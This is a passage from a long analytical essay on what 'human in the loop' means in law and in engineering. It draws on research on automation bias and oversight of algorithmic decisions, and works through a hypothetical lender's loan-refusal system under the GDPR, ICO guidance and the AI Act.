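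| *Pintarich* | A conclusion reached by a person | Yes | There is no decision, so the citizen cannot rely on it |
| UnitedHealth | Whatever the plan documents promised | Undecided, even if the reviewer is a clinician | The insurer has broken its contract |

The *Pintarich* test is the easiest to pass because it requires the reviewer to reach a conclusion but not to consider it carefully. An officer who glances at a score for ten seconds and decides to refuse has still gone through a mental process. European regulators would probably call this review a token gesture and treat the refusal as solely automated.

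## How well reviewers catch the machine's errors

Lawmakers who require a human reviewer and engineers who build a review queue both expect reviewers to catch some of the system's mistakes. Researchers have tested this with radiologists, recruiters, bankers, a judge and thousands of online participants. Reviewers catch some errors, but they miss many others and sometimes replace a correct result with a wrong one.

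### Why reviewers miss errors

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, describes two kinds of mistake that automation bias can cause. In a commission error, a person follows bad advice despite evidence against it, as when a loan officer signs a refusal even though the bank statements show a steady salary. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system gave no warning, as when an officer overlooks a forged payslip because the system didn't flag the file.

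The order in which reviewers see information also matters. An officer who sees a score of 0.31 before opening the file will tend to start from that number and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. According to Mitchell and colleagues, people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. Anchoring can affect even an officer who distrusts the model.

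Skills fade with disuse. An officer who has spent a year confirming scores has had little practice at judging an application from scratch, and a new recruit may never have learned how. Time pressure makes this worse, because overloaded people fall back on rules of thumb, and with one minute per file, the easiest rule is to follow the score.

Officers may also worry about blame. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the EDPS, the data protection regulator for EU institutions, warns that people may hesitate to override a system in case it turns out to be right. At the lender, an officer who approves a loan against the model's advice will have to explain any default, while one who wrongly refuses someone will probably never hear about it.

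An AI system's errors can mislead even experienced reviewers. The EDPS cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell significantly among radiologists at every level of experience.

### When errors are rare

People find it hard to stay alert when errors are rare. Suppose an officer checks all 3,500 of the lender's automatic refusals each month, and 2% of them, or 70, are wrong. An officer who always agrees with the system is right 98% of the time but catches none of the 70 errors. The table compares this officer with two who read the files.

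| Officer | Wrong refusals caught, out of 70 | Correct refusals overturned, out of 3,430 | Final decisions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always agrees | 0 | 0 | 98.0% |
| Reads carefully | 35 | 34 | 98.0% |
| Reads carefully but overturns too much | 35 | 103 | 96.1% |

The first two officers are equally accurate, but the second gives loans to 35 people whom the system wrongly denied. The third gives loans to the same 35 people but is the least accurate. A lender that measures only accuracy can't tell whether its reviewers are doing anything useful. It needs separate counts of the errors they catch and the correct results they overturn.

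When errors are rare, officers also learn to ignore their doubts. Suppose something looks odd to an officer in 60% of the wrong refusals and 10% of the correct ones. That makes 42 justified doubts a month and 343 unjustified ones, so only about 11% of the doubts are justified. An officer who investigates nine odd-looking files and finds one mistake may reasonably decide that the work isn't worth it.

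### What a risk score does to the person reading it

Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants estimated the risk of releasing individual defendants before trial or of lending to individual borrowers. Some also saw an algorithm's prediction, in a format that varied. Some formats improved people's estimates, but participants could not judge how accurate the predictions were in any format. Reviewers need that ability to choose well when to override a prediction.

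*Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2020) reports a later experiment in which 2,140 members of the public made decisions as well as predictions. Seeing a risk score changed how much weight participants gave to risk compared with other goals. This shift increased the racial disparity in pretrial detention by 1.9% and, when participants decided on government loans, reduced the aid they gave by 8.3%. Checking the scores for mistakes would not reveal this problem, because it can arise even when every score is accurate.

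*The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021) points out that people recruited online lack experts' experience and usually make predictions that don't affect any real decision. But the evidence from courts is not much more encouraging. Green reports that judges in several parts of the United States often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which increased detention. They also tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

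*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) analyses a randomised trial in which a real judge saw a risk assessment in some cases and not in others. The judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which releases a defendant on a written promise to return to court. The assessments did not make the judge's decisions more accurate.

Reviewers did better in an evaluation Green cites of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's erroneous scores. They may have known things about the families that the tool did not take into account.

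### Humans and AI together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare tasks scored on different scales, they used Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

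On average across the experiments, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23), but much better than people alone (g = 0.64). In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. The advice raised people's accuracy by 14 percentage points, but when they made the final choice, accuracy was 4 points lower than with the AI alone.

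The same experiment had people identify birds in photographs. The AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with its advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. This fits their averages, in which people working with AI did better than either alone when people were stronger (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54).

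The lender's officers are therefore most useful on cases where they can outperform the model, which is also the idea behind learning to defer. There are probably fewer such cases now than at the time of these experiments, because models have improved so much. Wilson and colleagues go further and suggest that better models may lead to poorer outcomes, but that doesn't follow from the averages. The loss is relative to what the AI would achieve alone, so a better model can make the final decisions more accurate even if human involvement lowers its accuracy by a larger amount.

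The meta-analysis is relevant to the law because people made the final choice in over 95% of the systems. The average loss was slightly larger (g = −0.27) for tasks that involved choosing between fixed options, such as loan decisions. But the results measure overall performance, which can fail to reflect a reviewer's contribution when errors are rare. A lender might accept slightly lower accuracy if its officers caught the most harmful mistakes.

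Vaccaro and colleagues also found that showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference. This is awkward for regulators, since the EDPS recommends that systems provide both.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) offer a possible reason in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They re-examined the same studies and found that a typical one gave people about 30 cases in a single session, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 studies had any conditions with feedback.

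When people received explanations without feedback, people and AI together clearly did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). When people received both explanations and feedback, the combination tended to do better (g = 0.30), although the range of plausible values included zero. Explanations may help only after people have learned when to trust the AI's reasoning. No study varied only the feedback, so another difference between the studies could explain the result.

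Practice alone may not teach reviewers to catch a machine's errors. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, a Parliament Magazine article by researchers, describes an experiment in which people used an algorithm over several rounds and received an explanation of how it worked. They still did not learn to disregard its poor recommendations.

### Professionals who knew the advice was biased

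The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination, one of the risks that Article 14 of the AI Act is meant to reduce. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 528 members of the public do timed sums and play a game that measured how much borrowed money they would return. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well.

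Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each chose one person from each of 12 pairs of these people, as if hiring or lending. A third decided alone, a third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

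Participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. They didn't follow either very closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. But the advice did affect their choices. Professionals deciding without AI had favoured women, while those with the fair AI showed no gender preference, and those with the discriminatory AI favoured men and discriminated against Italians.

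Participants' own preferences also mattered, as much with an AI as without one. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the main problem was algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Overseers rejected fair advice when it conflicted with their preferences and accepted biased advice more often when it agreed with them. A lender that worries only about rubber-stamping would miss that an officer who often overrides the model may be adding their own bias.

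The experiment also put fairness in conflict with money, because participants earned more if the people they chose performed well, and the generic models were more accurate than the fair ones (about 92% against 85%). In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 participants, people said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. An officer whose bonus depends on repayments would face a similar conflict.

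In a University of Washington experiment, participants chose three of five job candidates, first without advice and then with simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. Their choices tended to reproduce the AI's racial bias, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. The bias in their choices fell by 13% when they first took a test designed to reveal unconscious bias.

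### What UK employers were doing

The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, looked at how people review cases in ordinary work, which experiments can't show. Its March 2026 report, *Recruitment rewired*, draws on conversations with more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Many said their software only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores and chose who went through to the next stage. The ICO concluded that many employers were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it.

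Inadequate human review was mostly a problem for rejections. *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the ICO's report, includes a case study of a tool that marks job candidates red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review every score, but concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO regards the red rejections as solely automated decisions, although the successful candidates may have had a thorough human review.

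Employers had bought the tools to save that time. The ICO's *Key findings* gives the example of a company with around 10,000 applications for 100 jobs. Spending five minutes on each application would take 833 hours, while reading only the 300 with the highest scores would take 25. The company may hire good employees the second way, so it would have little reason to notice a strong candidate whom the software had marked red.

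Employers took part voluntarily, and the ICO did not audit them or measure how many candidates the tools had wrongly rejected. Volunteers may well be more careful than other employers, which would make the findings more worrying. Companies gave a more reassuring account in a government survey cited in the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), where 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs and only 2% reported no oversight. However, the survey covered all uses of AI, so its figures are not directly comparable with the ICO's findings, and a manager who only glanced at a red score could honestly report having checked it.

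### Can a human make a bad system look safe?

Green argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. He reviewed 41 policies on government algorithms and concluded that people generally can't perform the oversight these policies expect. If so, the requirement creates a false sense of security, and an agency can adopt a flawed system because someone is supposedly there to correct it.

Human review also shifts blame from the people who make and choose a system to the people who use it. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the technology blamed its users, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The detective had made a serious mistake, but senior officials had chosen the system, and the chief himself had said the system was wrong 96% of the time.

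An experiment with 292 people supports part of Green's argument. Sele and Chugunova, in *Putting a human in the loop*, let participants choose between an algorithm's prediction and another person's. More chose the algorithm when they could adjust its prediction afterwards. But they were least likely to adjust the predictions that were least accurate, and the final decisions were worse.

Green also sees a contradiction in *Loomis*, where the Wisconsin court allowed a risk score partly because the sentence would have been the same without it. There is no reason to use a score that never changes a sentence, but if the score does change sentences, the judge's independent reasons are not the safeguard the court took them to be.

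In 2021 Green complained that none of the policies defined meaningful oversight. Colorado and California now define it in some detail, but their definitions rely on the same things he doubted would work: the power to override (which the judges who detained more people already had), an understanding of the output, and attention to other relevant information.

Green wants agencies to justify each system in writing, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and to get public approval before using it. If people don't trust an algorithm without frequent overrides, he thinks the agency should improve it or stop using it. He doesn't want agencies to let algorithms decide without human review.

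The main reply is that most experiments tested people under poor conditions. Berger and colleagues make this point about feedback, and it applies to the employers too, since a manager with 10,000 applications and a column of red scores was unlikely to review them well. Even so, the reply supports Green's demand for evidence, because if good design can make oversight work, an organisation should be able to show that its own design does.

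### Which remedies have been tested

Some popular remedies have done badly in tests. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted despite training and explicit instructions to check the system, and experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more.

Showing advice only when it is likely to help has better support. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022), participants estimated the risk posed by each of 50 defendants before seeing any advice. Some then saw the algorithm's estimate every time, while others saw it only when a selective system predicted that it would help. The selective system gave advice in 37% of cases, and in about two-thirds of those the algorithm was more accurate than the person's first estimate. Participants who received selective advice made better predictions than those who received advice every time. Since both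 groups judged first, the comparison doesn't show whether judging first helps.

Mitchell and colleagues propose planting errors to check reviewers, and this could also supply the feedback that most experiments lacked. The lender knows the right answer in a case it invented, so it could tell officers the same day which errors they had missed. The evidence that this would improve their work is only indirect, because Berger and colleagues compared different studies.

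Protected time for reviewers is easy to justify but has less evidence behind it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) treats oversight as a job that someone has to design, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers between tasks to preserve their attention and skills. These are proposals, and none of the experiments above measured how error detection changes when a reviewer has ten minutes instead of one.

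The experiments also didn't test a requirement to give reasons for agreeing. Many organisations ask for a written reason only when someone overrides the system, which makes agreement the quicker choice. The lender could require a reason either way and insist that it mention something in the file other than the score. Officers might paste the same sentence into every file, so someone would have to read a sample of the reasons.

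The lender could test any of these changes itself. For example, it could plant 200 clearly wrong recommendations in the review queue, and have officers see the score first for half of them and judge first for the other half. If officers caught 30 of the 100 errors when they saw the score first and 45 of the 100 when they judged first, the difference would be unlikely to be chance. But if planted errors made up only 2% of the files, the test would need 10,000 files, or nearly seven months of the lender's queue. Planting errors at a higher rate would be faster, but officers who keep finding errors are likely to stay more alert than usual, so the test would overstate how many errors they normally catch.

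## Where the two meanings diverge in one lending system

Suppose a journalist asks the lender whether a human is in the loop when it decides on loans. The head of engineering says yes and gives three figures for the past month. Officers decided 1,500 queued applications, someone audited 85 automatic decisions, and the officers' decisions became 1,500 training labels for the next version of the model. People opened 1,585 of the 10,000 files, or about 16%, and most of those were the hardest for the model.

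The lender's lawyer starts with the 3,500 people whom the system refused automatically and finds that no person decided any of their cases. The lawyer and the head of engineering have both described the month accurately.

### The lawyer's count

An automatic refusal of online credit significantly affects the applicant, so Article 22 applies unless a person was meaningfully involved. The engineers' figures don't show that anyone was involved in this way. The queue contained other people's applications, and the labels will affect only future applicants. About 35 of the audited cases were refusals, but the auditor saw them only after the lender had sent them out.

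The audit doesn't count as human intervention after the decision either. *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), another part of the UK ICO's draft guidance, says a spot check doesn't qualify because the applicant didn't ask for it. In November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the final guidance as forthcoming.

The 3,500 refusals can still be lawful if the lender offers a review on request and, in the EU, has a valid exception. For a loan, the ICO suggests an applicant may need to know what data the system used, what period the data covered and which risk factors the system identified. The lender normally has a month to respond to a request. If the lender does all this well, its lawyer may accept a refusal that nobody saw before it took effect.

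The lawyer may be less satisfied with the queue, which the engineers consider their clearest example of a human in the loop. The lawyer asks what the officers saw, what they could change and what they did. Suppose the logs show that officers could approve any loan in the queue and that they read the bank statements in 1,200 cases. In the other 300, they looked only at the score and refused the 150 applicants who were below 0.5. A line of code could have made the same decisions, so a regulator might well treat those 150 refusals as solely automated too, which would bring the total to 3,650.

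The officers' other 600 refusals are human decisions, so Article 22 doesn't restrict them. That can leave those applicants worse off in one respect. Wilson and colleagues point out that the GDPR's rights to an explanation apply only to decisions that are solely automated, and that people may learn very little about a system once a human is involved.

A newer EU law on consumer credit fills much of this gap. Article 18(8) of Directive 2023/2225, as reproduced on the legal website Lawplayer, applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data, even if an officer makes the decision. The applicant can ask for an explanation, express their view, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented Consumer Credit Directive including data protection measures* gives 20 November 2026 as the directive's implementation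 date, although lenders' duties come from the national laws that implement it. Under those laws, all 4,250 refused applicants should be able to ask for a review, including the 750 whom an officer refused.

### Six differences

The lawyer and the engineers disagree about the lender because they are asking different questions.

| | The engineers ask | The lawyer asks |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Does human work make the system accurate enough to justify its cost? | Did the lender treat this applicant fairly, and who answers for the decision? |
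| Unit | How did the system do across 10,000 applications? | What happened to this application? |
| Timing | Will the label arrive before the next training run? | Did someone review the refusal before it took effect, or when the applicant asked? |
| Authority | Can this person supply a reliable label? | Can this person approve the loan? |
| Selection | Where is the model unsure? | Where are the consequences serious? |
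| Records | What are the error rates for each version of the model? | What did the reviewer see and do, and why? |

The engineers have a good reason to select uncertain cases. Suppose the model alone would get 25% of the queued cases and 5% of the automatic refusals wrong. An officer who decides 12 queued cases in an hour would see about three errors. If the same officer reviewed automatic refusals at ten minutes each, they would get through six in an hour and see an error about once every three hours. The officer would therefore find ten times as many errors per hour in the queue. But 5% of the automatic refusals is 175 people a month, and losing a loan is as serious for them as for anyone in the queue.

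Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces Article 22 to a 1978 French law that barred court decisions assessing someone's behaviour from resting solely on automated processing. The original legal concern was who made the judgment, so even a very accurate program would have broken the rule.

Lawmakers can also want several things from the same person. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles for a human in the loop, including correcting errors, protecting the dignity of the person affected and being accountable for the result. They advise lawmakers to specify which role they want, because the roles can conflict. For example, an officer who phones every refused applicant to hear their side may do a lot for their dignity but find few errors, and will have less time for the queue, where errors are more common.

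The difference over authority can cause practical conflict. Engineers value labellers who agree with each other, because a model learns poorly from inconsistent labels. OpenAI chose its contractors partly for how often they agreed with its researchers. A lawyer needs reviewers who can depart from the usual answer when a file justifies it. If the lender gave its officers a strict rulebook to make their labels more consistent, it might remove the discretion they need for their decisions to count as human in law.

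The table exaggerates the divide in some respects. A lawyer bringing a discrimination claim needs the overall distribution of decisions, because no single file can show that the lender refuses women more often than men with similar finances. An engineer investigating a fault often starts with one strange case.

### Two readings of 99% agreement

Suppose the lender now has officers sign off on all 3,500 refusals, and they agree with the model 3,465 times, or 99%. The engineers conclude that the officers add very little because the model is so good, and they propose dropping the review. The lawyer worries that the officers sign whatever they receive, in which case the lender is still making solely automated decisions. The table shows three situations that would each produce 99% agreement.

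| Situation | Model's wrong refusals | Wrong refusals the officers overturn | Correct refusals the officers overturn | Wrong refusals that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate model, careful officers | 35 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor model, hurried officers | 350 | 35 | 0 | 315 |
| Good model, officers who overturn at random | 70 | About 1 | About 34 | About 69 |

The engineers would be right about the first situation and the lawyer about the third. In the second, the officers do some useful work, but the lender would be seriously mistaken to take their agreement as proof that the model is accurate.

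According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019), the UK regulator advised organisations to look for reviewers who both routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs. Frequent agreement is a reason to investigate, but whether the review was genuine should be judged on evidence of what the reviewers did.

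The lender could investigate by giving the same mixed sample of applications to two groups of officers and showing the model's result to only one group. If the officers who see the result agree with it 99% of the time and those who don't see it agree 98% of the time, the officers are mostly reaching the same conclusions by themselves. If those who don't see it agree only 85% of the time, seeing the result is changing about 14 decisions in every 100. To find out whether those changes are improvements, the lender would also need some cases with known answers, such as planted errors.

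Requests for review provide another check. The ICO says that if reviewers regularly change decisions when people challenge them, the system may have a problem. Suppose 170 of the refused applicants ask for a review and the lender reverses 60 of the refusals. That is nearly twice as many as the officers overturned among all 3,500, which would be hard to explain if the first review was careful. It wouldn't mean that 35% of all refusals were wrong, though, for the same reason that appeals against UnitedHealth don't measure its overall error rate.

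### What the reviewer is able to change

Counting the files that people open doesn't show how much those people can affect. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to describe this using oracle machines, an idea from the mathematical theory of computation. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, ask an outside source (the "oracle") a question and continue with the answer. In the paper's model, the decision process is the program and the human is the oracle.

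They call a question a "real query" if the human's answer can change the final result. The human may also be able to stop the process, but stopping it produces no result, so this power alone doesn't make a query real. They then distinguish three setups by the number of real queries.

| Setup | Real queries | Example at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None | An officer can release a refusal or hold it, but cannot turn it into an approval |
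| Endpoint action | One, and the answer is the result | An officer reads the file and the score, then approves or refuses |
| Involved interaction | More than one, often with no limit set in advance | An officer and the system exchange questions and answers until they reach a result |

Each setup corresponds to a standard mathematical concept. Under trivial monitoring, the program computes a total function, meaning it produces a result for every application without help from the human. Endpoint action is a many-one reduction, in which the program turns the whole problem into one question for the human and uses the answer as its result. Involved interaction is a Turing reduction, in which the program can send the human many questions and base each one on the earlier answers.

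Baum and Laux would count an officer who can only release or hold a refusal as in the loop, because no refusal goes out without that officer. Chiodo and colleagues would put the same officer in their weakest category. The distinction is useful to a lawyer because an officer who can only choose "release" or "hold" has less authority than one who can choose "refuse" or "approve", even though both must click before anything happens. The 3,500 automatic refusals in the lender's original system fall outside even the weakest category if nobody could stop them.

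The model describes what a reviewer could change, which is easier to establish than what the reviewer contributes. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that a system could prompt its human with "What is 1+1?", or with a serious question whose answer it ignores. They also recognise that people don't behave like oracles. In their mathematics, a fixed series of 20 yes-or-no questions is equivalent to a single choice among 2²⁰ (1,048,576) options, but an officer who could answer the 20 questions could not choose sensibly from a list of a million.

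Their reading of the SCHUFA case shows the same difficulty. They say the bank's review looked like endpoint action but was trivial monitoring, because the human considered only the credit score, which software could easily have done. This is a sensible description of a rubber stamp, and it fits the lender's 150 refusals below 0.5. But it stretches their own definitions, since an employee who was free to approve the loan had a real query and didn't use it. The Court of Justice asked how strongly the bank drew on the score, which depends on behaviour as well as design.

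Chiodo and colleagues want the law to require at least endpoint action, and ideally involved interaction, for high-stakes decisions. In a credit assessment, the system might prompt the officer to consider whether the applicant's postcode is relevant, or what information could substitute for a missing credit history. The officer could then notice early that the system was relying on something it shouldn't use.

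After a long exchange, however, nobody may be able to tell whether the officer or the system caused the result, even with a full log. Chiodo and colleagues see an unavoidable trade-off, in which more human influence over the computation makes the result harder to explain and responsibility for it harder to assign. They offer no experiment showing that reviewers catch more errors this way, and they warn that long interactions can cause fatigue and let biases build up. If two officers gave different answers about the same postcode, the lender would also treat similar applicants differently.

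### Blaming the person who signed

A signature makes it easy to blame someone who may have had little chance of preventing the mistake. The main example in Chiodo and colleagues is a fatal accident in March 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car hit a pedestrian. An Uber employee sat at the wheel, ready to take over. The system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, then spent 4.1 seconds misclassifying them as a vehicle, a bicycle and other things. It warned the employee 0.2 seconds before impact, which is roughly a human reaction time.

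The employee faced all of the criminal liability, although investigators had criticised Uber's safety culture. Chiodo and colleagues describe people in this position as scapegoats and use the researcher Elish's term "moral crumple zone", which compares the human to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The human absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it.

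The employee was partly to blame. They had been looking down for about six seconds, allegedly at a phone, and a driver watching the road might have braked in time. But the car had been driving itself for 19 minutes with nothing for the employee to do, and Uber had designed a job that required constant attention under those conditions. Both failures contributed to the death, but only the employee was prosecuted.

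A person can also be blamed before anyone has examined the system. In April 2025, two men allegedly carried firearms past an AI security scanner at the Melbourne Cricket Ground, where staff manually searched the people it flagged. Early accounts suggested human error in the manual search. Chiodo and colleagues point out that if the scanner often raised false alarms, the staff may have been tired and used to finding nothing. The lender's officers would face the same problem if most of their doubts about refusals turned out to be unjustified.

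Chiodo and colleagues sort failures by whether they come from the AI, the workflow, the interface, the human or outside pressures. Suppose a loan officer reviews a wrongful refusal for one minute and signs it. The model had misread the applicant's income, a manager had set the one-minute target, the screen didn't show the bank statements, and the officer was tired. Only the tiredness concerns the officer, but the officer's name is the one on the file. Under the GDPR, the regulator would normally pursue the lender as the data controller, but the lender could still discipline the officer.

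Chiodo and colleagues point to UK asbestos cases as a possible model for sharing liability. In these cases, several employers had exposed workers to asbestos, and the workers later developed cancer. Nobody could prove which employer's asbestos had caused the disease. In 2006 the House of Lords held each employer liable in proportion to the exposure, so an employer responsible for 30% of the exposure paid 30% of the damages. A court could not easily apply this to the lender, because exposure time has no obvious equivalent for dividing responsibility between the model's provider, the lender and the officer. The court could at least ask whether the officer had the time, information and power to prevent the mistake.

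### Where both would say yes

Some arrangements put a human in the loop by both professions' standards. Suppose the lender treats every refusal by the model as a draft until an officer decides the case. Officers get ten minutes per case, the full file, training on the model's weaknesses and the power to approve the loan, and they record their reasons. The lawyer can then name the person who decided each case. The engineers get 3,500 extra labels a month, which are made more carefully than those from the queue and include cases where the model was confident. The lender needs about four more full-time staff to do this.

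The lender would still need other people. Nobody would review its 5,000 automatic approvals, so the engineers would want to keep the random audit. Once the AI Act's oversight rules apply, the lawyer would want someone who can monitor the whole system and stop it. Baum and Laux recommend dividing oversight into layers, with different people responsible for individual decisions, overall patterns and legal compliance.

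The arrangement would also depend on the officers still having enough time. If a manager cut the ten minutes to one, the engineers would still receive 3,500 labels a month and might not notice any change, but the lawyer could no longer safely describe the refusals as human decisions.

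## Whether human work during training can satisfy a legal mandate

Suppose the company that supplies the lender's model hired 60 experienced underwriters to label its training data. Three of them judged each of 20,000 past applications, and the company used the majority view as the label. The company now tells the lender that nobody needs to check refusals, because 60 experts are already in the loop.

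An engineer could accept that description, but whether the underwriters' work during training meets a legal duty depends on what the duty requires. Their work does not turn an automatic refusal into a human decision. It can help the company build a system that people are able to oversee, but someone still has to oversee it. The work counts directly toward compliance only under rules about how companies develop their models.

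### A decision about one applicant

The ICO's draft guidance addresses the company's claim almost directly. The ICO does not count design work as meaningful human involvement, because design happens long before any decision about a real person and so "cannot directly influence or alter a specific outcome".

Labelling is part of building a model, and the ICO's reason applies to it equally, though the guidance doesn't mention it. The guidance also excludes a person who only enters data for the system to process. A clerk who types in an applicant's salary at least handles that applicant's file, which the underwriters never did.

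The ICO's reason needs careful reading, because the underwriters did influence the refusals. If they had judged the old applications differently, the model would score new applicants differently. But they could not look at one applicant's result and change it. Under Baum and Laux's distinction, the underwriters affected the process as a whole rather than a particular result.

A German legal commentary, Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, reaches the same conclusion about EU law. It lists taking part in a learning system's training phase among the things that don't count as human involvement, along with programming the software, scanning documents and checking random samples.

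According to the commentary, it also doesn't matter at what stage of the procedure a person reviews the machine's result. But during training there was no result about this applicant for anyone to review, which weakens any argument the company might make that training counts as one of those stages.

Neither text binds a court, and the UK one may still change. The ICO's consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and the Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). A statutory code on AI and automated decisions is also coming, as Rijo reported in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (2026). But the regulator seems unlikely to reverse its position on design work. It has long held that human involvement must be active rather than token, according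 to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington.

Human work during training also fails to satisfy laws that reserve a decision for a particular kind of person. A Californian health insurer could have 100 licensed physicians label the files used to train its model. They would all hold the licence that SB 1120 requires, but none of them would have considered the history of the patient whose care the insurer now wants to deny.

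### Is the model only applying a human's rule?

The company has a better argument, based on the ICO's example of a till that only applies a shop's choice of payment cards. It could say that its underwriters set a policy on who should get a loan, and that the model applies that policy more consistently than tired officers would.

The ICO contrasts the shop with a lettings platform whose system decides whether someone may rent an expensive property. The system analyses the person's letting history, ratings from previous landlords, payment behaviour and "behavioural signals". The ICO treats the result as the system's decision because it depends on a judgement about how risky the person is. The lender's model makes the same kind of judgement.

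The line between a rule and an evaluation is not always clear. Suppose the lender used a handwritten scorecard that gave 30 points for two years in the same job, 30 for no missed payments and 40 for low debts, and refused anyone below 60. A manager would have chosen every number, so the scorecard is a rule set by a human, but it also uses facts about a person to estimate how reliable they are. It is probably better described as an evaluation, since the ICO's exception is for simple rules that don't involve one. If even the scorecard makes decisions, so does a model whose weights came from a training algorithm.

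If Thomas Helbing is right, the company would have a weaker case in the EU. He argues that Article 22 can cover even simple if-then decisions, such as those of a cash machine, because the test is whether a human is involved, not how complex the software is. The system must still evaluate the person to some extent, which excludes a door that only compares fingerprints. The article would cover a manager's scorecard, even though a human wrote every line.

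Foreseeability is a more practical way to tell a human's rule from a trained policy. The shop's owner knows which cards the till will reject before any customer arrives, but the underwriters have to run the model to find out what it will do with the next applicant. If the model uses 15 facts about each applicant, each with three possible values, there are about 14.3 million possible combinations. The 20,000 labelled applications cover at most 0.14% of them, and the training algorithm determined how the model treats the rest.

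It is also hard to say whose policy the model applies. Suppose one underwriter approves anyone with a steady job, a second anyone with savings, and a third anyone without debts. Their majority vote approves people who meet at least two of these conditions. None of the underwriters holds that policy, and each would disagree with some of the results.

The company could reply that people often set policies for cases they can't foresee. A bank's lending manual doesn't describe every customer, and a committee may have written it as a compromise. But an officer who applies the manual can notice when it doesn't fit a customer, and nobody is in a position to do that for the automatic refusals.

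The AI Act's definition of an AI system doesn't help the company either. As Nannini and colleagues explain, the Act defines such a system partly as one that infers from its input how to generate an output. A company that sells a model as AI in this sense will find it awkward to argue that the model merely carries out someone's instructions. But the Act has a different purpose from data protection law, so its definition would not decide the question.

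The company could get closer to the payment-card example by using the labels to find a simple rule, such as refusing anyone whose debts exceed their annual income. The lender's managers could then adopt the rule, knowing whom it would refuse. A UK regulator might accept that as a human decision, although the rule would still partly evaluate the applicant. The rule would probably be less accurate than the model, so the lender might wrongly refuse more people to strengthen its claim that a human decided.

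### Hearing an objection

Past raters also can't respond to an applicant. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant whose income fell last spring, and the applicant then explains that they were on parental leave. According to Thomas Helbing, Article 22(3) requires a human to consider the applicant's point of view, not just let them submit it, and a menu of prewritten statements to choose from is not sufficient.

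The lender could train a language model to read such objections, using the underwriters' judgements of similar ones. The model might handle objections about parental leave better than a hurried officer, and the lender could reasonably use it to correct obvious mistakes quickly. But an applicant who still wanted a person to reconsider the refusal would be entitled to that. The person could confirm the refusal after a proper review, since the applicant's right is only to a serious reassessment.

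The argument that the underwriters can't hear objections is strongest for reviews after a decision. It doesn't by itself show that the original refusal was solely automated, because a loan officer can make a human decision from a complete file without speaking to the applicant. The reason for calling the refusal solely automated is that the underwriters never considered the application.

The training work still matters to applicants. If the underwriters' labels reduced the number of wrong automatic refusals from 175 to 70 a month, 105 more people a month would get the loans they should have. The remaining automatic refusals would still be solely automated decisions. But the improvement would help the lender with a different duty, the GDPR's principle of fairness, which Helbing reads as requiring suitable statistical methods and demonstrably relevant criteria, with a higher probability of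 a correct result where a mistake could do more harm.

### Training a model that people can oversee

Article 14 of the AI Act gives training a larger role because it requires the provider to design a system that people can oversee while it is in use, and some of that design can take place during training.

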